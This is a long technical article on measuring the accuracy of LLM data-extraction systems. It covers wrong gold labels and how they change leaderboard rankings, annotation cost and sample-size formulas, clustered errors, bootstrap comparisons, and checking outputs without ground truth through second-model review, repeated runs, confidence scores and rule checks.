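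In the example with 1,000 cells, 20 of the 950 agreed cells are wrong. A random sample of 200 agreed cells would contain about four of these errors. From this, the team would estimate that 2% of the agreed cells, or 19, are wrong, and lower the model's score from 97.0% to 95.1%. The margin is wide, since four errors in 200 are compatible with an error rate between about 0.5% and 5%, so the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 96.5%. Without the sample, the team would report 97.0%, which is above this range.

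The reviewer should see agreed and disputed cells mixed, without being told which are which. Otherwise, the reviewer would tend to look harder for mistakes in the disputed cells.

#### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Latent-class models take another approach. They treat the true answer as unknown and estimate every annotator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. For a yes/no field on which each annotator is equally accurate for both answers, and errors are independent, the agreement between annotators 1 and 2 satisfies

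2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Three annotators form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies, so nobody has to settle the true answers.

The trouble is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose we apply the method to a gold standard and two models. Each model agrees with the gold standard on 91.4% of cells. If the models' errors are independent, they agree with each other on 90.5%. If they share most of their errors, they might agree on 98%:

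| | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if the models share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Each model | 95% | 95% | 99% |

In the last column, the method treats the models' agreement as evidence that they are right. It therefore attributes most of the disagreements to errors in the gold standard and ranks the gold standard below both models, although it is the most accurate of the three.

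More complex latent-class models allow for some dependence between errors, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different accuracy estimates. It recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions.

Running one language model many times doesn't provide the independent annotators that the method needs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven open models judge 250 items repeatedly. In every setting, a model's repeated judgements of the same item were correlated strongly enough to invalidate a statistical model that treats them as independent. The study covered only one kind of task, and it treated the published human labels as the truth, though some were hard to defend.

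*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, similarly relies on independence. It accepts a label if two separate systems, each a pair of models with human reviewers, agree. It multiplies the two systems' error rates to calculate an upper limit on the error rate, but the true rate can exceed this limit if the systems share errors.

### Errors in published answer keys

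Developers who use a public benchmark rarely check its answers. Goh and Mueller ran Cleanlab's error-detection software on several public extraction benchmarks, including ones built from financial news, lease contracts and texts containing personal data. They say every benchmark they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent answers. In the financial news benchmark, for example, annotators extracted some kinds of information from one text but not from equivalent texts.

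They publish examples but no error rates, so nobody can use their audit to correct an existing score. As vendors of the software, they also have a reason to emphasize the errors. The examples are still good evidence that errors exist.

Their corrected versions change more than the labels. For the financial set, they removed five ambiguous or overlapping fields and merged two others, so a higher score on the new version could come from better labels or from an easier task. They also used leading language models, which they don't name, to look for errors, so some of the models they tested may have helped to correct the labels.

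In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), who work at the data company Centific, studied a benchmark for finding personal data in customer-service texts. The benchmark has 24,939 texts in six languages, and two annotators independently labelled nearly all of them. An expert also labelled a sample from scratch. Of the 2,628 texts that had all the labels needed for a comparison, the expert's labels differed from the benchmark's on 22%.

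Not all of these differences are errors. When the two annotators marked the same words, they gave them the same type about 97% of the time. They disagreed more often about where an item begins and ends, for example whether a title is part of a name. A single disputed boundary makes a whole text count as different.

The benchmark's main fault was how it settled disagreements between annotators. A third annotation was supposed to resolve them, but about a tenth of the texts had a disagreement and no third annotation. In 98.7% of these cases, the benchmark kept the first annotator's labels. This rule was not in any released description of the benchmark.

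Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated the two annotators' labels as if they were the outputs of two systems, and scored both against the benchmark and against the expert:

| | F1 against the benchmark | F1 against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.6 | 86.7 |
| Annotator B | 88.8 | 86.8 |

Annotator A's lead of almost three points disappeared when the expert's labels were used for scoring, because many of the benchmark's labels were copied from A's answers. The effect varied by language. In Hindi, A led by 4.0 points on the benchmark but trailed by 1.3 against the expert's labels. The 1.3-point gap could be due to chance, but the change from one gap to the other was too large for chance to explain. In Swedish, A's score hardly changed.

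These scores come from people, so the effect on language models could be larger or smaller. But a model trained on A's labels would probably gain the same kind of advantage. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend keeping every annotator's labels and reporting how much a score changes when a different reasonable reference replaces the gold standard.

### When do wrong labels change the ranking?

If every model's errors are independent of the gold standard's, wrong labels reduce the gaps between models but don't change their expected order. The agreement formula shows why. The difference between two models' scores is

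(a₁ − a₂) × (g − (1 − g)c)

If the gold standard is 96.3% accurate on a yes/no field, a true accuracy gap of two points between two models shrinks to a measured gap of about 1.85 points. On a small test set, chance could still reverse the models' order.

The order can reverse even on a large test set if one model shares more of the gold standard's errors than the other. Suppose 40 of 1,000 yes/no labels are wrong:

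| | Cells the model gets wrong | Gold errors it repeats | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 1 | 97.0% | 93.2% |
| Model Y | 50 | 30 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Model Y makes more mistakes but scores almost four points higher. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed the same pattern for medical tests. An imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference between two tests' detection rates only when one test's errors, but not the other's, were closely correlated with the reference's errors.

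Northcutt and colleagues (2021), cited by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, showed that correcting wrong labels could change how models rank on classification benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited two popular benchmarks for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. It found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD and 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow.

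Some of the answers were plainly wrong. One query swapped latitude and longitude, and another counted kindergarten pupils when the question asked about grades 1 to 12. The totals also include questions with more than one reasonable reading. An AI agent found most of the candidates, and experts confirmed them. The agent missed 23 of 161 faults that an earlier audit of BIRD had found, so other faults may remain.

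To see how the faults affected the ranking, the team took 100 random examples from BIRD, corrected the 48 that needed it, and reran 16 systems. These are some of the results:

| System | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | not stated | one place lower |

After the ground truth was corrected, the system that had ranked first fell to seventh, and the average system moved five places. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was 0.32, which for 16 systems is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. The original results on the 100 examples had a correlation of 0.85 with those on the full set, so an unrepresentative sample probably doesn't explain the change.

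When the ground truth is wrong, a model can gain points by making the same errors as the annotators. In five examples, the annotators forgot to remove duplicates before counting, and CHESS lost points for removing them. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators in two of these examples and received credit for it.

But besides changing the answers, the team reworded 19 questions, corrected 17 background notes and altered the database for six examples. The ranking after correcting only the queries had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after all the corrections, so some of the movement in the ranking comes from giving the systems clearer questions. With 100 examples, a system can also move several places by getting a few more answers right.

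Extraction fields usually have simpler answers than database queries, and the error rates in the rheumatology study were far lower than those in BIRD. But leading extraction systems often differ by only a point or two, so a few dozen wrong labels per thousand could still change which one ranks first if one system's output matches more of those wrong labels than another's.

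## How much annotation is needed, and what does it cost?

A team can spend its hours checking labels more carefully or labelling more documents. To choose between the two, it helps to know how long annotation takes and how much each extra document adds.

### Measured times

Ferguson and colleagues give the most detailed record. Their annotators spent 67.9 hours on the 12,867 values in Contextual AI's benchmark, or about 19 seconds a value. The last two columns follow from their counts:

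| Documents | Hours per document | Values per document | Seconds per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company financial filings | 8.0 | 1,296 | 22 |
| Résumés | 0.7 | 144 | 18 |
| Sports results | 0.5 | 104 | 17 |
| Credit agreements | 0.3 | 27 | 39 |
| Research papers | 0.2 | 333 | 2.5 |

(The paper's own table gives an overall average of 2.7 hours per document, but 67.9 hours divided by 35 documents is 1.9.)

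Values in credit agreements took longest because annotators had to find about 27 of them in 137 pages. They spent 17 minutes on each agreement, so they must have searched for terms instead of reading the whole text. The 2.5 seconds per value for research papers is too short for typing. Most of those values are probably citations, which the annotators may have pasted in or converted with software. A team should therefore time a few of its own documents before it sets a budget.

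Medical reviewers work much more slowly. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, human raters needed 25 to 30 hours for 11 papers with 22 items each, or six to seven minutes per item. Many of those items require judgement, whereas most values in a financial filing only need copying.

A second person adds less time if they check the first person's work instead of starting again. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, an older study, measured a median of 16.4 minutes to extract the data from a trial and 8.0 minutes for a second reviewer to verify them. Independent double extraction would take at least 33 minutes, plus time for adjudication.

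Other studies timed people with and without a model's output. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* made this comparison for health studies, and *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* made it for groups of fields from clinical trials. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised trial with articles on mpox. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, timed four chemists transcribing drawings of chemical reactions.

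| Material | Without a model | With a model's output | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health studies | 36 minutes | 13 minutes | 64% |
| Groups of fields from trials | 114 seconds | 83 seconds | 27% |
| Mpox articles | 34.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 20% |
| Drawings of chemical reactions | 34 minutes | 11 minutes | 68% |

The time saved depends on how much of the job the model does. For the mpox articles, the model only wrote a summary, and the reviewers still had to assess each article and propose a clinical action. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and articles, Ishikane and colleagues estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes (95% interval −1.5 to 17.3), so the summaries may have saved no time. The trial had only five reviewers and 20 timed tasks.

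The chemists saved more time because a correct draft spared them from redrawing every molecule. They checked the drafts before annotating the same drawings from scratch, so any practice effect should have made the second task faster and the measured saving smaller. The checked records were also slightly more accurate than the ones they made from scratch (99.4% against 98.4%). Checking drafts can still bias the records towards the drafting model.

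### Prices

Published hourly rates vary widely. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice in China, paid undergraduates $7 an hour and legal experts with master's degrees $15. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for document search, also paid about $7 an hour. Its annotators needed ten minutes per question and its validators four, so each question cost about $1.60. Chen and colleagues assumed $30 an hour for chemists, based on US wages. At 19 seconds a value, annotating 1,000 values would cost about $37 at $7 an hour and $158 at $30 an hour. Annotating one of Ferguson and colleagues' financial filings would cost $240 at $30 an hour.

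Academic projects often understate the cost because the annotators are staff or volunteers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) estimates about €6,300 for 12 researchers who worked a total of roughly 520 hours. That is only about €12 an hour for a group that included professors and postdoctoral researchers, so the true cost was probably higher. The 22 *CroissantMiner* annotators were unpaid. They each contributed between 12 and 1,123 ratings, and Arda and colleagues needed several more rounds of assignments to get three ratings for every cell.

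Preparation and training add hours. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports 260 person-hours for the annotation stage alone, which its 13 annotators began after detailed training.

Model labels are far cheaper than human labels. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark built from accounting standards and company accounts, used three models to label pairs of short texts, at an estimated cost of $2.97 per 1,000 pairs for all three. This is a lower bound because it leaves out one model's reasoning tokens. The inputs were also short, averaging only 344 tokens per call. A team still needs some human labels to find out how often the models are wrong.

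### How many cells?

For a simple random sample of independent cells, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the accuracy the evaluator expects, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence.

Fuchs, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiologic Method Review at Scale*, used this method to plan their validation. They had a language model work out which version of the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score for a patient's other illnesses, researchers had used in thousands of medical articles. For one part of the task they expected 90% accuracy, and for two others 95%. With a margin of five points, the formula gives

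3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 138.3, so 139 articles

3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² = 73.0, so 73 articles

Two people labelled each article independently, and a third settled disagreements. The model's answers matched the gold labels for 94.9% of the 139 articles, and for 94% and 93% of the articles in the two sets of 73.

A margin of five points is enough to show that a method broadly works, but it is too wide to separate systems that differ by one or two points. Halving the margin requires four times as many cells:

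| Expected accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |
| 99% | 16 | 96 | 381 |

The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. A sample of 16 cells from a system that is 99% accurate will usually contain no errors, and the formula then gives a margin of zero.

When an evaluator finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. If a system's true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cells is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on e of about 3/n. So if an evaluator checks 300 cells and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. If the evaluator checks only 16, it could be as high as 17%, calculated exactly. To show that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cells, an evaluator would have to check about 3,000 cells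 and find no errors.

### Cells from the same document

Both calculations assume that cells are independent, but errors cluster within documents. If a model has misread the scale of a table, for example, checking a second amount from that table adds little information.

The design effect measures how much information is lost. If every document has m cells,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective number of cells = total cells / design effect

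The intraclass correlation, r, measures how strongly results within a document are correlated. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each document is either entirely right or entirely wrong. For 35 documents with 100 cells each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 3,500 cells provide as much information as about 321 independent ones. At 95% accuracy, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.7.

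Adding more cells from the same documents hardly helps. With r = 0.1, 35 documents can never be worth more than 350 independent cells, however many fields the annotators label. If the team instead labelled ten cells in each of 350 documents, those 3,500 cells would be worth about 1,840 independent ones. But opening more documents takes more time, especially if each one is 137 pages long.

The rule of three needs the same correction. If an evaluator finds no errors in 300 cells, but all 300 come from three documents, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 11% rather than 1%.

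Real documents also differ in length, which makes the loss larger. The formula still works if m is the sum of the squared document sizes divided by the total number of cells. For Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark, this gives an m of about 980, because seven filings hold 70% of the values. If r were 0.1, all 12,867 values would give about as much information as 130 independent ones.

The value of r varies between tasks, and evaluators rarely report it, but they can estimate it from how much accuracy varies between documents. With 100 cells per document and 95% average accuracy, the standard deviation of accuracy across documents would be about 2 percentage points if errors were independent and about 7 if r were 0.1.

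Published intervals sometimes ignore the correlation between items from the same study. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared ordinary human extraction with a process in which people checked a model's drafts. Checking drafts saved a median of 41 minutes per study and was 91.0% accurate, with an interval from 90.4% to 91.6%. The data consisted of 9,341 items from 63 studies, according to the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. Treating the items as independent gives exactly the published interval. But each study contributed about 148 items, and with a within-study correlation of r = 0.1 the interval would run from about 88.7% to 93.3%. The human-only process scored 89.0%, which is inside the wider interval, but a paired comparison could still detect a difference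 because both processes covered the same studies.

### Resampling documents and comparing systems

Evaluators can allow for clustering without estimating r by using the bootstrap, which resamples whole papers from the test set. For the 88 test papers in Arda and colleagues' study, a program draws 88 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score from all the cells in the drawn papers. It does this 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.709, the range was 0.688 to 0.729.

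The bootstrap works poorly with very few documents. Ferguson and colleagues have only five sets of sports results, and resampling those five can't show how a model would do on an unfamiliar layout. The bootstrap also doesn't account for wrong labels or a judge's mistakes.

To compare two systems, it is better to look at where their results differ than to compare their separate intervals. Suppose systems A and B process the same 1,000 cells:

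| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 935 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 45 |

A scores 95.0% and B scores 94.0%. The systems differ on only 20 cells, with A right on 15 and B right on 5. The interval for the difference in accuracy is 0.1 to 1.9 points, so A is probably better, even though the separate intervals, about 93.6% to 96.4% for A and 92.5% to 95.5% for B, overlap a good deal. McNemar's test uses the same two counts.

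That calculation again treats cells as independent. If all 15 cells that only A got right came from one document, they would be weak evidence that A is better in general. The paired bootstrap avoids this assumption by resampling whole documents and recalculating the difference between the two systems each time.

Arda and colleagues used the paired bootstrap to compare a single call to Sonnet 4.6 with four systems that split the work into several steps using the same model. The best of the four scored 0.652, which was 0.057 lower than the single call. All four differences were statistically significant, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. This correction matters for a leaderboard because 24 systems form 276 pairs. If all the systems were equally good, about 14 of those pairs would still appear significantly different at the 5% level by chance.

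### Rare fields

Even a large test set can provide almost no information about a model's accuracy on a field that few documents fill in. In *CroissantMiner*, only 4% of papers describe how the dataset's creators filled in missing data. The test papers contain two such descriptions, so a model's measured success rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if the model finds both, its true success rate could be as low as 22%.

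If a field appears in 4% of papers, a team would need about 1,250 randomly chosen papers (50/0.04) to get 50 instances on average, and nearly 1,600 to be 95% sure of getting 50. The papers without the field show whether the model correctly returns null, but a few hundred of them are enough for that.

The team can save work by annotating only the rare field in the extra papers and skipping the other 29. It can also find instances quickly by searching for words such as "imputation", but this misses papers that describe the same thing in other words. A model is likely to miss those papers too, so its measured recall would be too high. Choosing papers in which a model has already found a value is worse, because the sample would contain no papers where that model missed the value.

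### Random, stratified and error-seeking samples

A simple random sample gives an unbiased estimate without weighting, but annotators spend most of their time on common, easy cells. A stratified sample divides the material into groups, such as kinds of document, and draws a set number from each. For example, Fuchs and colleagues drew a separate sample of 73 articles that cited the index but, according to the model, had not calculated it. Only 580 of the 13,030 articles that cited a version of the index were of this kind, so a random sample of 139 would have contained about six.

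An error-seeking sample concentrates on cells that are probably wrong. Chen and colleagues trained a program to estimate the probability that each extracted reaction was correct. Reviewers who checked the lowest-scoring 20% of reactions would find 68% of the errors, compared with 20% if they checked the same number at random.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) used a similar approach to repair two benchmarks for translating sentences into formal logic. A model judged each label and suggested a replacement for any it marked as wrong. In a simulation, a reviewer who never made mistakes had to check 20% of the labels in one benchmark and 5% in the other before 90% of each benchmark's labels were correct. Checking the original labels at random would have required reviewing 76% in both. The order of review explains only part of the difference, since much of it comes from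 the model's replacements, which count even before the reviewer checks them.

Such samples are useful for finding errors but give misleading estimates of accuracy. About 18% of the reactions Chen and colleagues extracted were wrong. Errors must have made up about 61% of the fifth with the lowest scores and about 7% of the rest. Someone who checked only the lowest-scoring fifth would conclude that most of the extractions were wrong.

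Reweighting corrects this if the team also checks some of the cells that looked fine. Suppose a system returns 10,000 cells and a program flags 1,000 of them as suspicious. The team checks 200 from each group:

| Group | Cells | Checked | Wrong | Each checked cell represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 5 cells | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 45 cells | 180 |

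The raw error rate in the sample is 84 out of 400, or 21%. The weighted estimate is 580 out of 10,000, or 5.8%, with a margin of about 1.9 points if cells are independent. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of about 2.3 points, so the design is slightly more precise and gives the team 84 errors to study instead of about 23.

The four errors among the unflagged cells account for almost a third of the estimated total. If the team had happened to find eight errors there, the estimate would rise to 7.6%. It therefore makes sense to check more unflagged cells when the aim is to estimate accuracy, and more flagged cells when the aim is to find errors. If the team checks no unflagged cells, no weighting can recover the overall error rate.

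### Spending a fixed number of hours

Suppose a team has 100 hours for annotation, which would cost $3,000 at $30 an hour. One annotator takes an hour to annotate a document with 100 cells. A second, independent annotator takes another hour, and adjudication takes half an hour.

Suppose also that a single annotator gets 8% of labels wrong, 5% through slips and 3% by misreading vague instructions. Double annotation reduces the slips to 1% but does not reduce the misreadings, since both annotators misread the instructions in the same way. Spending 20 hours on a pilot and better guidelines reduces the misreadings to 1% but does not prevent slips.

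The model's true accuracy is 95%, its errors are independent of the annotators' errors, two wrong answers never match, and r is 0.1:

| Plan | Documents | Wrong labels | Expected score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, as many documents as possible | 100 | 8% | 87.4% | ±2.1 |
| Two annotators and adjudication | 40 | 4% | 91.2% | ±2.9 |
| Better guidelines, one annotator | 80 | 6% | 89.3% | ±2.2 |
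| Better guidelines, two annotators and adjudication | 32 | 2% | 93.1% | ±2.9 |

The first plan has the narrowest margin of error, but its score is almost eight points too low. The last plan covers a third as many documents as the first and comes closest to the true accuracy. Adding documents reduces only the random error, so a larger set with the same faulty labels would narrow the margin without correcting the score.

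The first plan may be best for ranking systems, because more documents make it easier to detect a real difference between them. But this holds only if all the systems share the annotators' misreadings to the same extent, and vague instructions make shared misreadings more likely.

The benefit of a third or fourth annotator depends on why labels are wrong. In *CroissantMiner*, even a tenth rater would not have resolved the ambiguity in the "publisher" field.

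Chen and colleagues had four chemists independently annotate all 3,613 reactions, which would take about 970 hours at the speed they measured. The four differed on 5.5% of reactions, and adjudication changed only 22 records. The team then compared every reaction with its source again and changed 2,661 fields in the drawings from articles and 299 entries in those from patents. Fields and records are different units, and some changes may have only affected notation, but the four annotators had evidently agreed on many entries that the team later changed. After two annotators, checking the finished labels against the source may therefore be a better use of the remaining hours than a third or fourth independent pass.

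## What can be checked without a ground-truth set?

A team without ground truth can still compare a system's output with the source documents. This works much better for checking the values the system returned than for finding those it missed.

### Checking the returned values

The simplest method is to draw a random sample of the values the model returned and check whether each one is supported by its document. The share of supported values estimates precision. In the trial report from the first section, a checker would accept seven of the model's ten values, including the reworded outcome. The start date, the funder and the number of patients with nausea would fail, so precision is 70%.

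The checker only has to look for the ten values, not fill in every field, so this takes less work than full annotation. It also counts correct values that are missing from a gold standard. In the study of old animal-experiment reports at Bayer and Roche, Vieira-Vieira and colleagues counted a value as a false positive whenever the human curators had recorded none, so a correct value the curators had overlooked would count as an error. A checker with the report open would accept it.

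But this check can't detect omissions. The model also missed the country and the rash record, so neither is among the ten values. If the model had returned only the drug, its precision would have been 100%.

Lists also need to be checked for duplicates. Someone who checks one value at a time would accept the same answer twice if it were worded differently, because the document supports both copies. Surdeanu (2013), in *Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation*, describes a competition in which systems searched about two million documents for facts about people and organisations, such as a person's employer or a company's founders. Assessors marked each answer as correct, inexact, redundant or wrong. When a system repeated an answer in different words, only one copy earned credit and the other lowered precision.

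### What a page number or quotation adds

Checking is faster when the system gives the location of each value. But the best system in LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* had an F1 of 84.9% with pages and only 46.4% with exact locations. Zhang and colleagues accept a location if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of the total area they cover. A predicted box of the right size can therefore be shifted sideways by up to a third of its width. For a short word, that is a few millimetres, so some boxes that fail would still lead a reviewer to the right line.

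Evidence saves the most time in long documents, but some systems stop providing it there. The page-level F1 of the extraction service Extend fell from 61.7% on short documents to zero on those of more than 50 pages. The F1 of LlamaExtract's best version fell only slightly, from 89.7% to 87.1%.

Other systems return a quotation. *RegExtract* (2026), a benchmark of regulations on the industrial chemicals known as PFAS, scores quotations by their word overlap with the passage in the ground truth. If a document states a fact twice, a system that quotes the sentence missing from the ground truth may score poorly even though its evidence is just as good.

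A program can easily check whether a quotation occurs in the document, but a match doesn't show that the quotation supports the extracted value. For example, a model might say that Pfizer funded the trial and quote a genuine sentence from the trial report that says only that Pfizer made the tablets. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) therefore adds a second step, in which a language model judges whether the passage supports the value. The share of values that pass estimates precision, though the judge's mistakes can skew it.

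Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, show how little it can mean that a value is on the page. The team, from the Singaporean bank OCBC, had two models extract fields from business documents. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Documents | Values found on the page | Values that match the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 85.4% | 51.7% |
| Synthetic invoices | 95.0% | 60.2% |
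| Advertising orders | 97.9% | 63.3% |

At least a third of the values were on the page but didn't match the label. In one case, a model mistook the page's print time for the date of issue. Some of the other mismatches may be due to the labels. For example, the study treated the start of an advertising campaign as the date of issue.

A calculated value, such as the 124 patients in the trial report, needs two passages as evidence, one for each arm.

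### Asking a second model

A second model can review every extracted value, which people rarely have time to do. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, tested this at the software company Box on a public set of contracts. The second model received the contract, the schema and the extracted values. It returned a score, plus a corrected value where it detected an error.

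| | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor matches ground truth | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Reviewer matches ground truth | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Reviewer matches extractor | 86.3% | 78.4% |

Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a candidate value is easier than finding one from scratch. Their reviewer helped, but it missed many errors. The extractor was wrong on 26.7% of values, and the reviewer changed only 13.7%. If these percentages cover the same cells, the reviewer left at least 13.0% of values wrong and unchanged, about half of the extractor's errors. Some of these may be faulty labels, since the team found annotation errors in the dataset.

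The table also shows why a reviewer's approval rate is a poor estimate of accuracy. Without ground truth, the team would have known only that the reviewer agreed with 86.3% of the values, which is 13 points above the measured accuracy.

Box uses such a reviewer to monitor its live system because privacy rules prevent the company from storing customers' documents. The reviewer's scores averaged 100% for fields that hold a language and 49.5% for ordinal numbers. The scores are useful for noticing a weak type of field or a sudden drop in quality, but they don't measure accuracy.

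Models can also review each other. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction*, Schneider, Maitra and colleagues (2026) showed three models one another's answers about a machine-learning paper and let them revise their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for correctness rose from 0.87 to 1.00, but its score for following the instructions fell from 1.00 to 0.60. The test covered only one paper, so it shows little more than that revising an answer can make it more correct but less faithful to the instructions.

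### Repeated runs and confidence scores

Running the same model several times is another common check. If the answers differ and only one can be right, at least one run is wrong. If they agree, the model may have made the same mistake each time. For example, if a document uses 3/4/2023 to mean 3 April, a model that reads the date in the American order will probably return 4 March in every run.

Two studies compared agreement between repeated runs with the model's stated confidence. Both measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across three sets of documents and two models, Jin and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73 for agreement between five runs, and 0.55 to 0.74 for stated confidence. They conclude that many extraction errors are systematic,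 so repeating the run doesn't reveal them.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, got similar results for GPT-4o, an older model, on 267 fields from invoices. This study also tested token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the text it produced:

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
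| Classifier that combines 40 signals | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| The same classifier, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

Token probability measures a model's confidence in its output, which can be high even when the model has misread a blurred scan. A classifier based mainly on how clearly text-recognition software could read the relevant area of the page did better, with an AUROC of 0.896.

Kumar also had GPT-4o read each document in two ways, once by filling in each field and once by listing whatever it found. The first way tends to produce invented values for absent fields, while the second tends to miss inconspicuous ones. A classifier based mainly on agreement between the two readings reached 0.828. Unlike the five-run score, the classifier learned from labelled examples, but it makes sense that two readings with different weaknesses reveal more than five similar ones.

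The paper's main result needs correcting, though. Kumar reports that the 80% of values with the highest scores were 99.1% accurate. But only 73.3% of all values were correct, so even with a perfect ranking, the top 80% could be at most 91.6% accurate (73.3/80).

#### Cleanlab's trust scores

In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) tested a scoring method from their company, Cleanlab. The method sends the document and the output to a checking model five times, with different instructions. In some calls the model scores the whole record, in some it scores each field, and in some it lists suspicious fields before scoring the record. The method then averages the results.

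It combines field scores into a record score using the harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall, so three fields at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a record score of 0.30. This suits records that count as wrong if any field is wrong.

The method had the highest AUROC for whole records on all four of Cleanlab's datasets and for all five models that produced the outputs. *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025), a company blog post about the same tests, reports a 25% improvement in precision and recall. For single fields, the method also beat a judge that makes a separate call for each field. The method always makes five calls, so it uses fewer than that judge only when a schema has more than five fields.

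Cleanlab also chose the competing methods, so a test by someone else would be more convincing. The benchmark doesn't support the post's claim that people could review just the 1–5% of cases with low scores and automate the rest. No model got more than 77% of records entirely right on any of the datasets, so at least 23% contained an error. Even if the scores flagged errors perfectly, reviewing 5% of the records would leave errors in at least 18%. A company with easier documents could do better.

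### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the accuracy of the values that receive it. For example, 90% of the values with a score of 0.9 should be right. The calibration error in the table above is the average gap between score and accuracy across groups of values with similar scores.

Scores can be well calibrated without ranking values by how likely they are to be wrong. If 73% of values are right, a program that gives every value a score of 0.73 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which values to check. In Kumar's results, agreement between runs was better calibrated than the 40-signal classifier but much worse at finding errors. Goh and Mueller aim only to find errors, so a Cleanlab score of 0.9 doesn't mean the value has a 90% chance of being right.

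If a score were calibrated for a team's own documents, its average would estimate extraction accuracy on those documents without further labels. Models' own confidence is rarely well calibrated enough for this. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, cites evidence that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse.

Recalibration corrects the scale of the scores by comparing them with known results, so it needs labelled values, preferably from similar documents. When Kumar applied the invoice classifier to shop receipts, its calibration error was 0.237, and recalibrating it on labelled receipts reduced this to 0.025. Kumar says that about 165 labelled values appear to be enough, but the paper describes a five-fold procedure, which in its usual form would have used about 660 at a time.

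Jin and colleagues use labelled values to choose a cutoff above which the bank can accept values without review. With a limit of 10% errors among accepted values, the bank could accept at most 7% of fields using the models' own signals. A score that also used the position of the value, the legibility of the print and a second model's answer raised this to between 49% and 72%. A 10% error rate is high for payments, and with a 5% limit the range fell to between 28% and 68%. The labels can come from the sample checks that banks already make on processed documents, as long as the samples include automatically accepted documents.

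### Rule checks

Some errors contradict the rest of the record or basic facts, and a program can find them without a model:

- the net amount plus tax must equal the gross amount
- a trial can't end before it starts
- the number of patients with a side effect can't exceed the number in the trial
- an international bank account number must pass its built-in checksum

In Cleanlab's example, a model returned the date 2024-02-31 for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The trust score was only 0.03, but a check for valid calendar dates would also have rejected February 31.

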